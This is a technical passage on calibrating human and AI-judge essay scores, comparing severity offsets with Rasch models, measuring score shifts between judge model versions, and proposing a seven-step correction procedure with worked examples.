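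A model trained on human labels may learn the rater effects in them. In *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality*, Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018) found that when human ratings showed severity or central tendency, essay-scoring software trained on them could show the same effects. The obvious remedy is to adjust the labels before training. *Neural Networks or Linguistic Features?* describes doing this with the Facets program for essay-scoring models, adjusting only for severity to keep the model simple.

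How much correcting for severity helps depends on what the model learns from. If one rater scored both responses in a pair, that rater's severity cancels out of the preference, and a reward model can't learn it. But if a severe rater gives a 5 to a response worth 7, and another rater correctly gives the other response a 6, a preference based on these scores will teach the model to prefer the worse response. Adjusting for severity would fix that. A model trained to reproduce the scores themselves would learn severity whether or not the same rater scored both responses.

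Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish did not retrain any model on adjusted scores. *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022) provides a small test, using models that predict how listeners rate the sound quality of speech. Raters were identified for only 8,190 of the training samples, so the correction could have little effect on training. Correcting the test labels lowered the models' measured error, but this may be only because the corrected labels were less noisy. That is a good reason to correct labels before judging a model, but it is not evidence that the model improved.

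Even a perfect adjustment for differences between raters leaves any leniency they share, and the trained model would inherit it.

### Does the Rasch model do better?

| Study | Correction | Rasch model | Test on held-out work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Offset per language | No | No |
| Sunkavalli | Offset, line or percentile mapping per judge | Only to describe severity | Yes |
| Morandi | Line or curve | No | Yes, with a simulated judge |
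| Jain and colleagues | Two error rates per judge | No | Yes |
| Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish | Severity and thresholds per human rater | Yes | No |

None of these studies compares a Rasch correction with a simple offset on held-out work, so none shows that the Rasch model does better. Cong and colleagues fitted Rasch models to AI judges, and Choi and colleagues fitted a related model, but both groups used their models to diagnose problems rather than to correct scores.

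Sunkavalli's audit comes closest to a comparison. It ranked the judges by severity using two ways of fitting the Rasch model and a simple average of each judge's scores. All three gave the same order, as expected when every judge scores every essay. Exam boards can rarely afford to have every human rater do this, but AI judges are cheap enough. The entire study, with over 110,000 calls, cost about $460.

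The Rasch model could still do better near the ends of a scale, where subtracting a fixed number of points overcorrects, or when human graders have each scored only some of the anchors. A fair test would give both methods the same anchors and compare their errors on new answers, reporting the top and bottom of the scale separately.

Correcting for severity also doesn't necessarily change which judge is best. Sunkavalli subtracted each judge's offset on each criterion and ranked the judges again by their agreement with human scores. Several pairs of neighbouring judges swapped places, but no more than random corrections would have caused. The test could have missed small changes.

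### When the judge changes

Any correction applies to one version of a judge. Besides the shifts of 45 and 133 points between versions of Claude Sonnet, Sunkavalli found that Nova 2 Lite scored 125 points higher than Nova Lite and that Llama 4 Maverick scored 71 points lower than Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 19 points lower than Opus 4.5.

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would see marks fall by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations, even if the students wrote equally well. Calibrating each version on the same 100 essays reduced this false decline to an average of 0.1 points. In a single switch, the remaining error would usually be within 13 points.

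Detecting a change takes fewer essays. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions had at least an 86% chance of revealing each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. Tracking the judge's agreement with human marks also works, but less well. With 20 essays, it had a 77% chance of detecting the largest Sonnet shift, and it doesn't show the direction or size of the change.

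The old version may not be available for this comparison. Claude Sonnet 4's provider restricted access to it partway through Sunkavalli's study, and the model then refused all 12 essays that Sunkavalli used for routine checks. Developers should therefore store scores for a fixed set while the old version still works.

### A procedure for correcting scores

These results suggest the following procedure for a developer who needs pointwise scores.

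1. **Score a fixed set with every judge.** Use the final prompt and the kinds of text the judge will meet in practice, with parallel translations if it will work in several languages.
2. **Add human anchors across the quality range.** Between 30 and 100 are enough for an offset, but each language needs its own, since a panel of judges can't reveal leniency that they share. Morandi warns that taking too many anchors from one end of the scale can distort the slope, so any extra ones from the ends should get less weight.
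3. **Record uncertainty.** Have the judge score each text several times and keep the spread of the scores. Negative log-likelihood alone is a poor substitute.
4. **Inspect the error by quality and by uncertainty.** If two people score each anchor, group the texts by one person's score and measure the judge's error against the other's, which avoids regression to the mean.
5. **Choose an offset, a slope or human review.** High uncertainty alone is no reason to take off points, as a variance penalty on rewards does, because the score may already be too low.
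6. **Validate on held-out items.** Check the average, the typical error on individual items, and the wrongful passes and fails at the threshold that matters.
7. **Repeat after every update** to the model or the prompt.

Step 4 needs more anchors than estimating an offset does. With the 160-point errors that remained in Sunkavalli's audit, 100 anchors give a standard error of 16 points for a judge's offset. For the difference in average error between the half of the anchors the judge is more certain about and the other half, the standard error is 32 points. 100 anchors would therefore often be too few to detect that a judge is 50 points more lenient when uncertain.

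Three invented judges illustrate step 5. Each scores equal numbers of answers worth 2, 5 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The table gives their average scores and the size of the random error, which is equally likely to raise or lower a score. Judge C is uncertain about a quarter of the answers.

| Answer worth | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C, certain | Judge C, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 2 | 2 |
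| 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 9 | 6.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Random error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Judge A is one point too lenient on every answer. Subtracting 1 from its scores reduces the root-mean-square error from 1.12 to 0.50. If the judge were too lenient only when uncertain, the developer should subtract the point only from those scores. Subtracting the average excess from every score would make the scores too low where the judge was certain and leave them too high where it was uncertain.

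Judge B has no average error, so an offset does not help. Doubling each score's distance from 5 corrects the averages but also doubles the random error, to 1. For individual scores, it is best to multiply the distance by about 1.7, which reduces the typical error from 1.32 to 0.93 but leaves the weak answers' average still too high, at 2.4. A developer who mainly wants to catch bad answers might still prefer doubling.

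Judge C's averages are right at every level of quality, and its typical error is 1.09. The best slope reduces this only to 1.00, because it pulls the reliable scores towards the middle along with the unreliable ones. Sending the uncertain quarter to a human grader would reduce the error to 0.43, if the grader makes no mistakes.
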